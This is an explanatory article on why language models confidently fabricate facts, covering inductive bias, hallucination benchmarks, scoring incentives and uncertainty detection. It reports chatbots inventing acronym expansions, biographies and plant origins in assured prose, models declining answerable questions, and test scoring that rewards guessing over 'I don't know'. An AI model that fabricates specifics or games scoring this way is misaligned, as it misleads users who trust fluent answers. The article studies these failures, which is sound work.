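# Confident fabrication in language models: inductive biases, spurious associations and the illusion of expertise

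## What confident fabrication is, and the ideas needed to explain it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They sometimes make false or unsupported statements in the same assured prose they use for facts. Researchers call a plausible statement of this kind a hallucination. A fabrication is a hallucination that gives a specific invented detail, such as a date, name or reference, when the model lacks the information.

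In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that this is a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and Claude's answer does not fit the letters. A diagram in the article shows what is apparently the true expansion, the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots abstained, which would have meant declining to answer or asking where the user had seen the abbreviation. This single example illustrates fabrication but does not show how common it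 is.

### Errors that look similar

Definitions of hallucination differ on whether it includes repeating a mistake from the training data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) counts any plausible but false statement. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) counts any claim that the training data do not support, which, taken literally, includes a lucky guess. Suppose thousands of web pages give the wrong year for a battle and a model repeats it. This is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second. Under either definition, the model has not fabricated the year, because it took it from its data. Cleaning the data would help with such errors, but it would not have helped with PGGB. Kalai and colleagues argue, and offer a proof, that models would still invent details even if their training text contained no errors.

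Telling the two apart requires searching the training data, which the makers of most commercial models do not publish. HALoGEN, a 2025 benchmark, nonetheless sorts wrong facts by whether they appeared in pretraining text, and *HalluLens* (2025) also assesses answers with reference to the training data.

A model can also contradict a document the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says a company's revenue exceeded analysts' expectations when the news article being summarized says it missed them. This is a failure of faithfulness, which is agreement with the text or instruction the model was given. Factuality is agreement with the world, and the two can conflict. If a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, the reply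 is factual but unfaithful to the passage.

Fabrication is mostly a problem of factuality, but the categories overlap. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model has an encyclopedia entry explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country with no capital. It still names a capital, "Freedstadt", which is made up and contradicts the source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures, which is a good reason to check the definition before comparing two published hallucination rates.

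Fabrication also differs from deliberate deception. A liar knows the truth, or believes they do, and says something else to mislead. In a fabrication there is no true detail to hide. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and for his birthday, it gave three different answers to each question, all wrong. This variation looks more like a system drawing plausible answers from a wide pool than one concealing facts it has stored. The answers alone cannot settle this, though, since a model might hold a fact internally and still output something else.

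### How a model produces an answer

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From these, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program then picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, imagine a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do with interest rates, where the model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1.

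The model doesn't look anything up in this loop unless the developer has attached a search tool. Given the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it assigns nearly all the probability to tokens that begin a date, because a date nearly always follows such words in human writing. It will probably produce the right date if the birthday appeared often in the training text, but it will produce a date even if the birthday never appeared there.

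The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model on a very large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of whatever token actually came next. OpenAI points out that the statements in this text are not labelled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Spelling and matching brackets follow rules, and errors in them disappear as models grow. OpenAI uses photographs of pets to explain why birthdays, which follow no rule, are different. An algorithm can learn from millions of photographs to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm could learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. Country capitals are also somewhat arbitrary, but they recur so often in the training text that models rarely get them wrong.

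Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, or on people's ratings of the model's replies. It turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, it also gives the model a systematic tendency to agree with the user. Developers use this stage to reduce hallucination. One method, refusal fine-tuning, adds examples in which the right reply to a question about an unknown subject is "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, but they think that tests that reward guessing slow progress. The three PGGB answers came from models that had been through both stages.

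### Several curves through the same points

A set of examples does not determine what a learner should conclude about cases outside it. For example, the straight line y = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but so do the curve y = x³ − 3x² + 3x and infinitely many others. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9, and the three points give no reason to prefer either. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its training data equally well.

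Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes a simple way to build in such a preference. The learner may use any power of x, but each one adds a penalty, and higher powers are penalized more heavily. The total penalty is the sum, over every power j, of its squared coefficient times γʲ, where γ is some number above 1. With γ = 2, the line's penalty is 2 × 1² = 2, and the curve's is 2 × 3² + 4 × 3² + 8 × 1² = 62. Both fit the points exactly, so the learner prefers the line.

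Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because the learner can still fit the curve if further data require it. A hard bias rules some solutions out. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the standard warning that a learner limited to straight lines cannot learn the relationship y = x², however much data it has.

A neural network's inductive bias can come from its architecture, its training procedure or its objective, which is the quantity that training is designed to minimise.

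- Architecture: language models take in tokens and not letters, and Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why they miscount the letters in a word.
- Training procedure: large networks often have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reviews research on why gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce error, seems to arrive at settings that also work on new cases.
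- Objective: Wilson's penalty belongs here. So does next-token prediction itself, which gives credit for likely text whether or not the text is true.

### Surnames, birthplaces and Raul

A spurious association is a statistical link in the training data that does not determine what is true in an individual case. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of surnames ending in "-kov", which often go with Russian birthplaces. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people with such surnames in the training text were born in Russia. Guessing Russia would then usually be right, but any particular person with such a surname may well be Bulgarian. A model that has learned the pattern but has no information about the person will tend to give a Russian city as the birthplace.

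*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that confident fabrication comes from the same mechanism as useful inference. If so, better engineering may not be able to simply remove it. Suppose a model learns from examples that people who live in a certain place speak French. When it then learns that Raul lives there, it reasonably infers that he speaks French. If the examples pair the place with Java instead of French, the model infers in the same way that Raul codes in Java, although where he lives is no reason to think so.

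The researchers tested this on five openly available models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each test paired five facts with five consequences. They gave the models both the fact and its consequence for a fifth of a list of fictitious people, and only the fact for the rest. They then checked where the paired consequence ranked among ten candidate answers, with 0 as the top rank. The average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for real pairs of cities and languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for four sets of arbitrary pairs, such as professions with colours.

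That upper figure is about what chance would give. A model that had learned only which five candidates were of the right type would average 2. Of the 20 results on arbitrary pairs, 17 beat that average, so the habit is strong but can be overcome. Two of the three exceptions came from the test that matched cities with the wrong languages, where what the models had learned in pretraining presumably worked against the habit.

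Huang and colleagues also looked for the source of this behaviour in a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the architecture behind most current chatbots. A network that kept two of its weight matrices separate could infer consequences from facts, while one that stored only their product could not. They trace the difference to the solutions that gradient descent favours in each case, so the inductive bias here lies in the architecture and the training procedure together. A model that never generalised beyond its examples would not claim that Raul codes in Java, but it would not infer that he speaks French either.

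### What "confident" means

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three things. The first is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens it produces. This is often summarized as entropy, which is low when the probability is concentrated on one option. Pesaranghader and Li's interest-rate example has an entropy of about 0.90, which would drop to about 0.4 if a single word had a probability of 0.9. The second is agreement across repeated answers. Wang and colleagues ask each question ten times and take the share of answers that match the most frequent one, which they call self-consistency. The third is assured wording that the user reads, such as "Of course!" Researchers sometimes ask a model to rate its own confidence, say from 1 to 5, but the model generates that rating as text, in the same way as the answer.

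One of these can easily be high while another is low. The chatbot that gave three dissertation titles worded each answer confidently, but none of the answers agreed. A model may also divide its probability between "4 July", "July 4th" and "the fourth of July", so that each phrase gets a low probability even though all three mean the same thing. Errors are harder to catch when all of these signals are high. A model that has learned a strong association may give the same wrong birthplace every time, with high probability and in confident prose, and Pesaranghader and Li warn that entropy measures fail completely on errors of this sort.

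Calibration is how closely confidence, stated or implied, matches the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9, and it gets 45 right, or 75%. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.5, and it gets 20 right, or 50%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first group and zero in the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the questions, which here is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

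Good calibration does not prevent fabrication. A model that assigns equal probability to each of a stranger's 365 possible birthdays is perfectly calibrated, but if it must give one date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates hallucinations from correct answers. It is the chance that the detector gives a random hallucination a higher suspicion score than a random correct answer. Suppose a detector scores two hallucinations 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.6 and 0.2. The hallucination has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

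The surname example shows why both measures are necessary. Suppose a model gives Russia as the birthplace of 100 unknown people with "-kov" surnames, each time with a confidence of 0.9, and 90 of them were born there. The model is perfectly calibrated on this group. But the ten wrong answers have the same confidence as the 90 right ones, so a detector that relies on confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 on this group, which is no better than chance.

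### The illusion of expertise

The illusion of expertise is the impression of knowledge that a text gives when it isn't based on any. Readers have learned to take fluency, precision and an assured tone as signs of knowledge, and this works fairly well with human authors. When a person writes that a fund is closed-end and trades in New York, somebody usually knew or checked. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes language models as predicting plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts, so a model can name the stock exchange without anyone having known or checked it.

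The illusion depends on the reader as much as on the text. Someone who works at the Production Guild of Great Britain would recognize that all three PGGB answers are wrong, while someone who had seen the abbreviation in an email might copy one of them into a reply. Measuring how often people are fooled therefore requires studies of readers, not just tests of the model. In an ordinary conversation, readers have only the wording to judge by, because they can't see the token probabilities and few of them ask the same question ten times.

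## Testing models on questions they cannot answer

Testers can choose questions whose answers are already settled, which a reader in an ordinary conversation can't do. They usually either ask hard factual questions and sort the replies into correct, wrong and abstained, or ask about things that do not exist, so that any specific description must be invented.

### Hard questions with known answers

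SimpleQA is a widely used test of the first kind. It has 4,326 short factual questions, including one about the years when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A second language model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

In September 2025 OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its smaller models. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

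These shares give at least three different "hallucination rates". gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of all questions wrongly, which is the rate OpenAI uses. That is 54% of the questions it attempted (26 out of 48), the rate *HalluLens* uses, and 33% of the questions it did not get right (26 out of 78). For o4-mini, the three rates are 75%, 76% and 99%. The last rate comes closest to measuring fabrication, because it shows what the model does when it fails to produce the right answer.

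Even that rate is only an approximation, because it includes mistakes copied from the training text and leaves out lucky guesses.

### Names that refer to nothing

Questions about nonexistent things largely avoid both problems. If a bookshop never existed, the training data can't contain a wrong description of it, and no guess about it can be right. The NonExistentRefusal task in *HalluLens* uses two kinds of invented names.

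To make the first kind, the researchers took real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines and swapped words between them. The biological names came from a public database with over 145,000 records, and the medicines from a list of 250,000 drugs. The researchers checked every new name against these sources to make sure it wasn't real. This gave them 8,000 invented names, 2,000 in each category, including "Penapis lusitanica" for an animal.

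For the second kind, language models brainstormed names of businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Models often recognize that names they made up are fictional, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore had two models propose names and a third combine them, and rotated the roles. They searched the web to confirm that the names didn't exist, and ended up with 1,950.

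The model under test then receives an ordinary request, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" A judge model, Llama-3.1-70B, classifies each reply by whether it treats the thing as real. The false acceptance rate is the share of replies that do.

A model that declined every request would get a perfect score on this task, so the benchmark needs its companion test, PreciseWikiQA. That test has 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia pages that the models presumably trained on. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models, all from 2024 and now several generations old.

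| Model | Accepts swapped names | Accepts brainstormed names | Declines Wikipedia questions | Wrong when it answers them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 7% | 83% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 7% | 52% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11% | 2% | 57% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 78% | 8% | 81% |

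Llama-3.1-8B rarely accepted an invented name, but it also declined most of the questions it should have been able to answer. Its good score on invented names is therefore largely due to its tendency to decline questions in general. Claude 3 Sonnet, however, declined more than half of the Wikipedia questions and still accepted 60% of the swapped names, so a model that often declines questions about real subjects won't necessarily decline questions about invented ones.

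Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B are the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them. The later model answers more readily. It answered 40% of the Wikipedia questions correctly, up from 30%, but it also accepted swapped names 67% of the time, up from 41%.

All 13 models accepted swapped names more often than brainstormed ones, probably because swapped names keep pieces of real names, which have associations. One Claude model described the nonexistent plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico. The word "brandegeei" honours a botanist who collected in Mexico, and it appears in the names of real Mexican cacti. If the model guessed Mexico from that word, it made the same kind of spurious association as the Russian birthplace for a "-kov" surname. HalluLens didn't test this explanation, and the two sets of names also differ in subject matter.

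### Obscure people and fluent biographies

Most gaps in a model's knowledge concern real things that few people have written about. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (July 2026), Li and Shi tested 36 models on 4,685 real people, tools, papers and other entities. They gave the models a name with a short description of the person's role and field, asked what they knew, and told them to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognize the name.

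A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checks for at least one specific, correct fact that nobody could have guessed from the description. The entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that supply such a fact. Well-known machine-learning methods average 0.92. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad average 0.12, so about four of the 36 models supply such a fact about a typical medallist.

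The test requires a specific fact because a model can write a plausible biography of someone it doesn't recognize. If the prompt describes a person as a computer scientist who works on databases, a model that has never seen her name can still write that she has published widely on query processing and advises doctoral students. Li and Shi checked whether an automatic measure could distinguish such replies from those that showed recognition. They scored how similar each reply was in content to a reference text, with 1 meaning identical. Replies that showed recognition averaged 0.88 and other replies averaged 0.80, but the two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them.

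Li and Shi found one cluster of models that often refused to answer and another that never did. The second cluster always produced a confident-looking biography, even though the prompt explicitly offered "unknown" as an answer. A score based on fluency or topical coverage would make these models look knowledgeable, whereas NameRank gives them no credit for what they invent.

NameRank doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates, though, because a reply with one true fact and five false ones still passes, and a vague reply can fail without being false. Li and Shi's results on 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 are more informative about fabrication. They sorted the events by how many people had read the Wikipedia article in the first year. For the most-read tenth, 95% of replies showed recognition, 1% were refusals and 4% were neither. For the least-read tenth, the figures were 61%, 12% and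 27%. Refusals become more common as events become more obscure, but failures of recognition increase by much more. Some of the 27% will be replies that only repeat the prompt, so the share of inventions is lower.

Li and Shi also put 45 fictional entities through the same procedure. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, as was almost certain, since there are no true facts about them to state. The result shows that the judge rarely accepts false claims. Li and Shi report that the strongest models refused nearly all of these prompts, while smaller open models were more likely to make something up.

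In a separate test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to say which of two entities they knew more about, with "neither" as an option. Li and Shi ran 684 comparisons between a fictional entity and one the model knew, and a model chose the fictional one only once. These models did far better than the 2024 models did on HalluLens, but the tasks also differed. Avoiding a false claim of knowledge is presumably easier when comparing two entities than when asked to describe one.

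### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of guessing partly on the way researchers mark tests. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, its expected score from guessing is

p − L(1 − p).

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

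Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right (p = 0.3). With no penalty for a wrong answer (L = 0), guessing scores 0.3 on average, so the model should guess. With L = 1, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the model should abstain. As the penalty grows, the model needs to be more confident before it guesses: p must exceed 0.75 when L = 3 and 0.9 when L = 9.

Rewarding abstention can create the same incentive. If a wrong answer earns nothing and an abstention earns t = L/(1 + L) points, the model should again guess only when p is above t. A model told that "I don't know" earns 75% credit should guess in the same cases as one told that errors lose 3 points.

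When wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even guessing a stranger's birthday can improve the expected score. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any question that a grader marks simply right or wrong. At least one possible answer has some chance of earning the point and an abstention has none, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. This argument is separate from their theorems about pretraining, which explain why errors arise in the first place.

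They then examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest abstention may still score lower than a fabricated answer. Humanity's Last Exam, another of the ten, also reports calibration error, but a well-calibrated model can still fabricate answers.

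Some tests reward abstention. One bias test asks which of two people planted a bomb without giving enough information to tell, and counts "I don't know" as the right answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. OpenAI argues that the main benchmarks have to change their scoring, because a few tests like these can't outweigh hundreds that penalize abstention.

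The arithmetic here is sound. Whether leaderboards have made models guess more is harder to establish, because that would require knowing how companies choose what to train and release. A developer can resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored two points lower than o4-mini on accuracy. Three of the four people who wrote the article work or worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in attributing the problem to benchmarks that the whole industry shares.

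### Two answers from each of four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to test whether a developer who looked only at benchmark scores would adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

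The test used two kinds of instruction. Under a closed rubric, the prompt contains only the question. Under an open rubric, it also explains the marking, for example that abstaining earns 50% credit. The table gives the average scores, first without the consistency check and then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
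| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The closed-rubric scores are enough to work out how often each model was right and wrong. With no penalty, the score is simply the share of correct answers. With L = 1, it is the share correct minus the share wrong. Subtracting the second score from the first therefore gives the share wrong. For GPT-5 without the check this is 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44, and the remaining 0.07 are abstentions. The same subtraction for every model gives these shares, which rounding may put out by a point or so:

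| Model | Without the check: correct / wrong / abstained | With the check: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

Kalai and colleagues accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and used its default settings. They don't describe a search tool, and the accuracies look like those of models answering from memory. The companies have since released newer models, so these rates apply to the models available in early 2026.

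Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers, mainly because it gave the most correct ones. On the 29% of questions it didn't get right, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining (28 of the 29 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.5 gave the fewest correct answers but abstained on about half of the questions it didn't get right. Which of them hallucinates less depends on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those the model didn't get right. Kalai and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, since they did not tune the settings or equalize the cost.

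The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only about a third from Claude. Most of the remaining wrong answers were probably ones that the model gave twice, which the check cannot catch. A model may repeat a wrong answer when it has learned a strong association or a mistake from the training text.

Under the closed rubric with no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. Under the open rubric, it raised every score at both penalties. However, abstaining is pointless at L = 0, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check there with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points at L = 0 therefore shows that choosing between two attempts helps a little, but it isn't evidence about whether abstaining helps.

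Stating the marking scheme raised scores even without the check. At L = 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The effect was clearest in a further run with GPT-5-mini. With no marking scheme in the prompt, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When told to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on 1.5%. It answered an extra 62% of the test but gained only about 6 percentage points of accuracy. If its other answers stayed roughly the same, about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess. GPT-5-mini evidently has some information about which questions it can answer, and uses it when not told to guess. Under the same instruction to guess, o4-mini got 20.2% right, so the newer GPT-5-mini was now more accurate as well.

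The models did worse at higher stakes. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. A negative score means that the model was right on less than L/(1 + L) of the questions it attempted. At L = 3, the models were in effect told to answer only if they were more than 75% sure, but fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. They abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but still not enough.

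Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an open rubric has a weakness, because people hardly ever state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model could learn to be careful whenever a prompt mentions scoring and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. A closed rubric is closer to everyday use, but the tester has to decide how bad each error is, since a wrong elevator capacity matters more than a wrong acronym.

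### What can distort the results

The choice of questions probably affects a hallucination rate more than anything else. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, which let him spot false statements that another tester might miss. Several models, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing, but GPT-5 got 44% of SimpleQA wrong. Both results can be accurate, because SimpleQA consists of hard questions and Monperrus is one researcher whose life is presumably fairly well documented online. Neither result measures how often GPT-5 hallucinates in general use.

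Reference answers can be wrong too. A language model wrote the PreciseWikiQA answers from Wikipedia passages, and *HalluLens* reports that 97.2% of a checked sample were correct. A model that knew everything would therefore appear to get nearly 3% of the questions wrong. This hardly matters for a model with an 81% error rate, but it would matter a great deal for one with a 4% rate.

Automated judges add errors of their own. The judge of invented names in HalluLens agreed with people 94.77% of the time. Llama-3.1-405B's false acceptance rate on brainstormed names was 2.28%, which is smaller than the judge's disagreement rate of about 5%, so small differences at that level are not very informative. Judges also vary in strictness. Li and Shi gave the same 538 replies to three judges from different companies. Gemini found recognition in 57% of them, Claude in 58% and GPT-5.1 in 42%. All three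 ranked the groups of entities in the same order, so comparisons under one judge are more reliable than absolute figures. Judges do better on narrower tasks. The judges that Monperrus tested on hallucinations that had already been identified reached an F1 of 0.93. F1 combines the share of false statements a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are justified, and its maximum is 1.

Few people ask about a species with a scrambled Latin name, and a model might learn to reject such artificial names without becoming any more careful about real but obscure people. For the brainstormed names, a web search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing by that name exists. A small Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, for example, could exist without leaving much trace online. A model may also decline a question for reasons other than ignorance. Google's Gemma models declined every question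 about the invented medicines, but they also decline questions about real medicines.

Some replies hedge, as when the Claude model placed its nonexistent plant in Mexico and then added, "That's about all the factual information I can confidently provide." HalluLens still counts this as a false acceptance because the reply treats the plant as real. That seems right here, since the reply presented the Mexican origin with confidence. A reply such as "I would guess Mexico, but I don't recognize this species" is harder to classify, because it names a specific place without any knowledge of the plant but doesn't claim expertise. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstained leaves no category for an answer like this. A grader has to count it as an error or an abstention, so a model that often hedges could have a high or a low hallucination rate depending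 on the grader's choice.

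## Measuring how confident a model is when it is wrong

A grader who sorts replies into correct, wrong and abstained marks a wrong answer the same way whether the model gave it a probability of 0.3 or 0.97. The difference matters for catching errors automatically, because a program that withholds every answer with a probability below 0.5 would stop the wrong answer at 0.3 but not the one at 0.97.

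### Token probabilities and entropy

The most direct measure is the probability the model assigned to its answer. If the answer has N tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is their product. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually average the logarithms, (1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and exponentiate the result to get the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so a low perplexity means high confidence. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, the geometric mean is 0.71 and the perplexity is 1.41.

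Averaging token probabilities across a sentence can hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence about where someone was born. Nine tokens have a probability of almost 1, because the question and the grammar make them predictable, and the town has a probability of 0.6. The geometric mean is still 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, average this way to correct for length but acknowledge that the correction has little theoretical justification. Testers can avoid the problem by looking only at the first token of the actual answer, here the town, or at the gap between its probability and that of the next most likely token.

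Next-token entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, depends on the probability of every token the model could have chosen at a given position. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 when one other token has the remaining 0.4, but 3.07 when 400 other tokens have 0.001 each. Neither entropy nor the chosen token's probability distinguishes doubt about a fact from doubt about how to phrase it.

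### Agreement between repeated answers

A tester can get around the phrasing problem by asking the same question repeatedly and comparing what the answers mean. Self-consistency counts only the largest group of matching answers, while semantic entropy uses all the groups. The 2024 article uses semantic entropy, introduced the year before, to detect what it calls confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one example, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B was asked what the protein STARD10 does, and it variously answered that the protein regulates a signalling pathway, cell migration, meiosis and lipid metabolism. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids.

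The method has three steps:

1. The program samples ten answers to the question, varying only the random draw of tokens.
2. A second language model, GPT-3.5, compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about France's capital.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the share of group c.

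If the token probabilities aren't available, P(c) can be the fraction of answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version works about as well.

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times where an obscure novelist called Petkov was born. Six answers mean Moscow, three mean Sofia and one means Kazan. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30 nats. The self-consistency is 0.6.

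If the model instead answers "Moscow" all ten times, although Petkov was born in Sofia, semantic entropy is 0 and self-consistency is 1, the same values as for ten correct answers. Neither measure can detect an error that the model repeats in every answer, which is presumably why detectors are less accurate when researchers add a strong correlation to the training data.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, mostly trivia, biomedical questions and school mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. These figures include errors the model makes consistently, which the method was not designed to catch, so it probably does better on arbitrary errors. It also flags some correct answers. For example, LLaMA gave the launch of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the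 program put these in separate groups.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ simply because they mention different things. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to them. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) instead resamples the whole text 25 times and checks whether each version supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. With only three groups, the entropy can't exceed 1.10.

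### Stated confidence and linear probes

Testers can also ask the model how confident it is. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) calls this explicit confidence, as opposed to implicit confidence, which an observer infers from probabilities. The answer is often uninformative. In *Performance of the Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the Chinese nurse licensing examination, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more on 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones, so flagging every score below 8 would have caught only four errors.

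In a variant called P(True), the tester shows the model several of its own answers and asks whether the main one is true. The confidence score is the token probability the model assigns to the option "True". In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.698, though it seemed to improve with model size.

A linear probe uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while producing its output. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds these products and a constant b, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Researchers set w and b by training on answers they have marked right or wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy with less computation. A probe may learn patterns that hold only for its training questions. The probe Farquhar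 and colleagues tried did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another.

| Signal | What the tester needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, perplexity | Probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Wrong answers get lower probabilities than right ones |
| Next-token entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives as well | A spread of options reflects doubt about the fact |
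| Self-consistency | Several answers to one question | Wrong answers vary |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a program that compares meanings | Wrong answers vary, and the program groups them properly |
| Stated confidence | One extra question | The number the model writes tracks its accuracy |
| Linear probe | Activations and a set of marked answers | Activations differ between right and wrong answers, and in the same way on new questions |

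### Errors that stay the same
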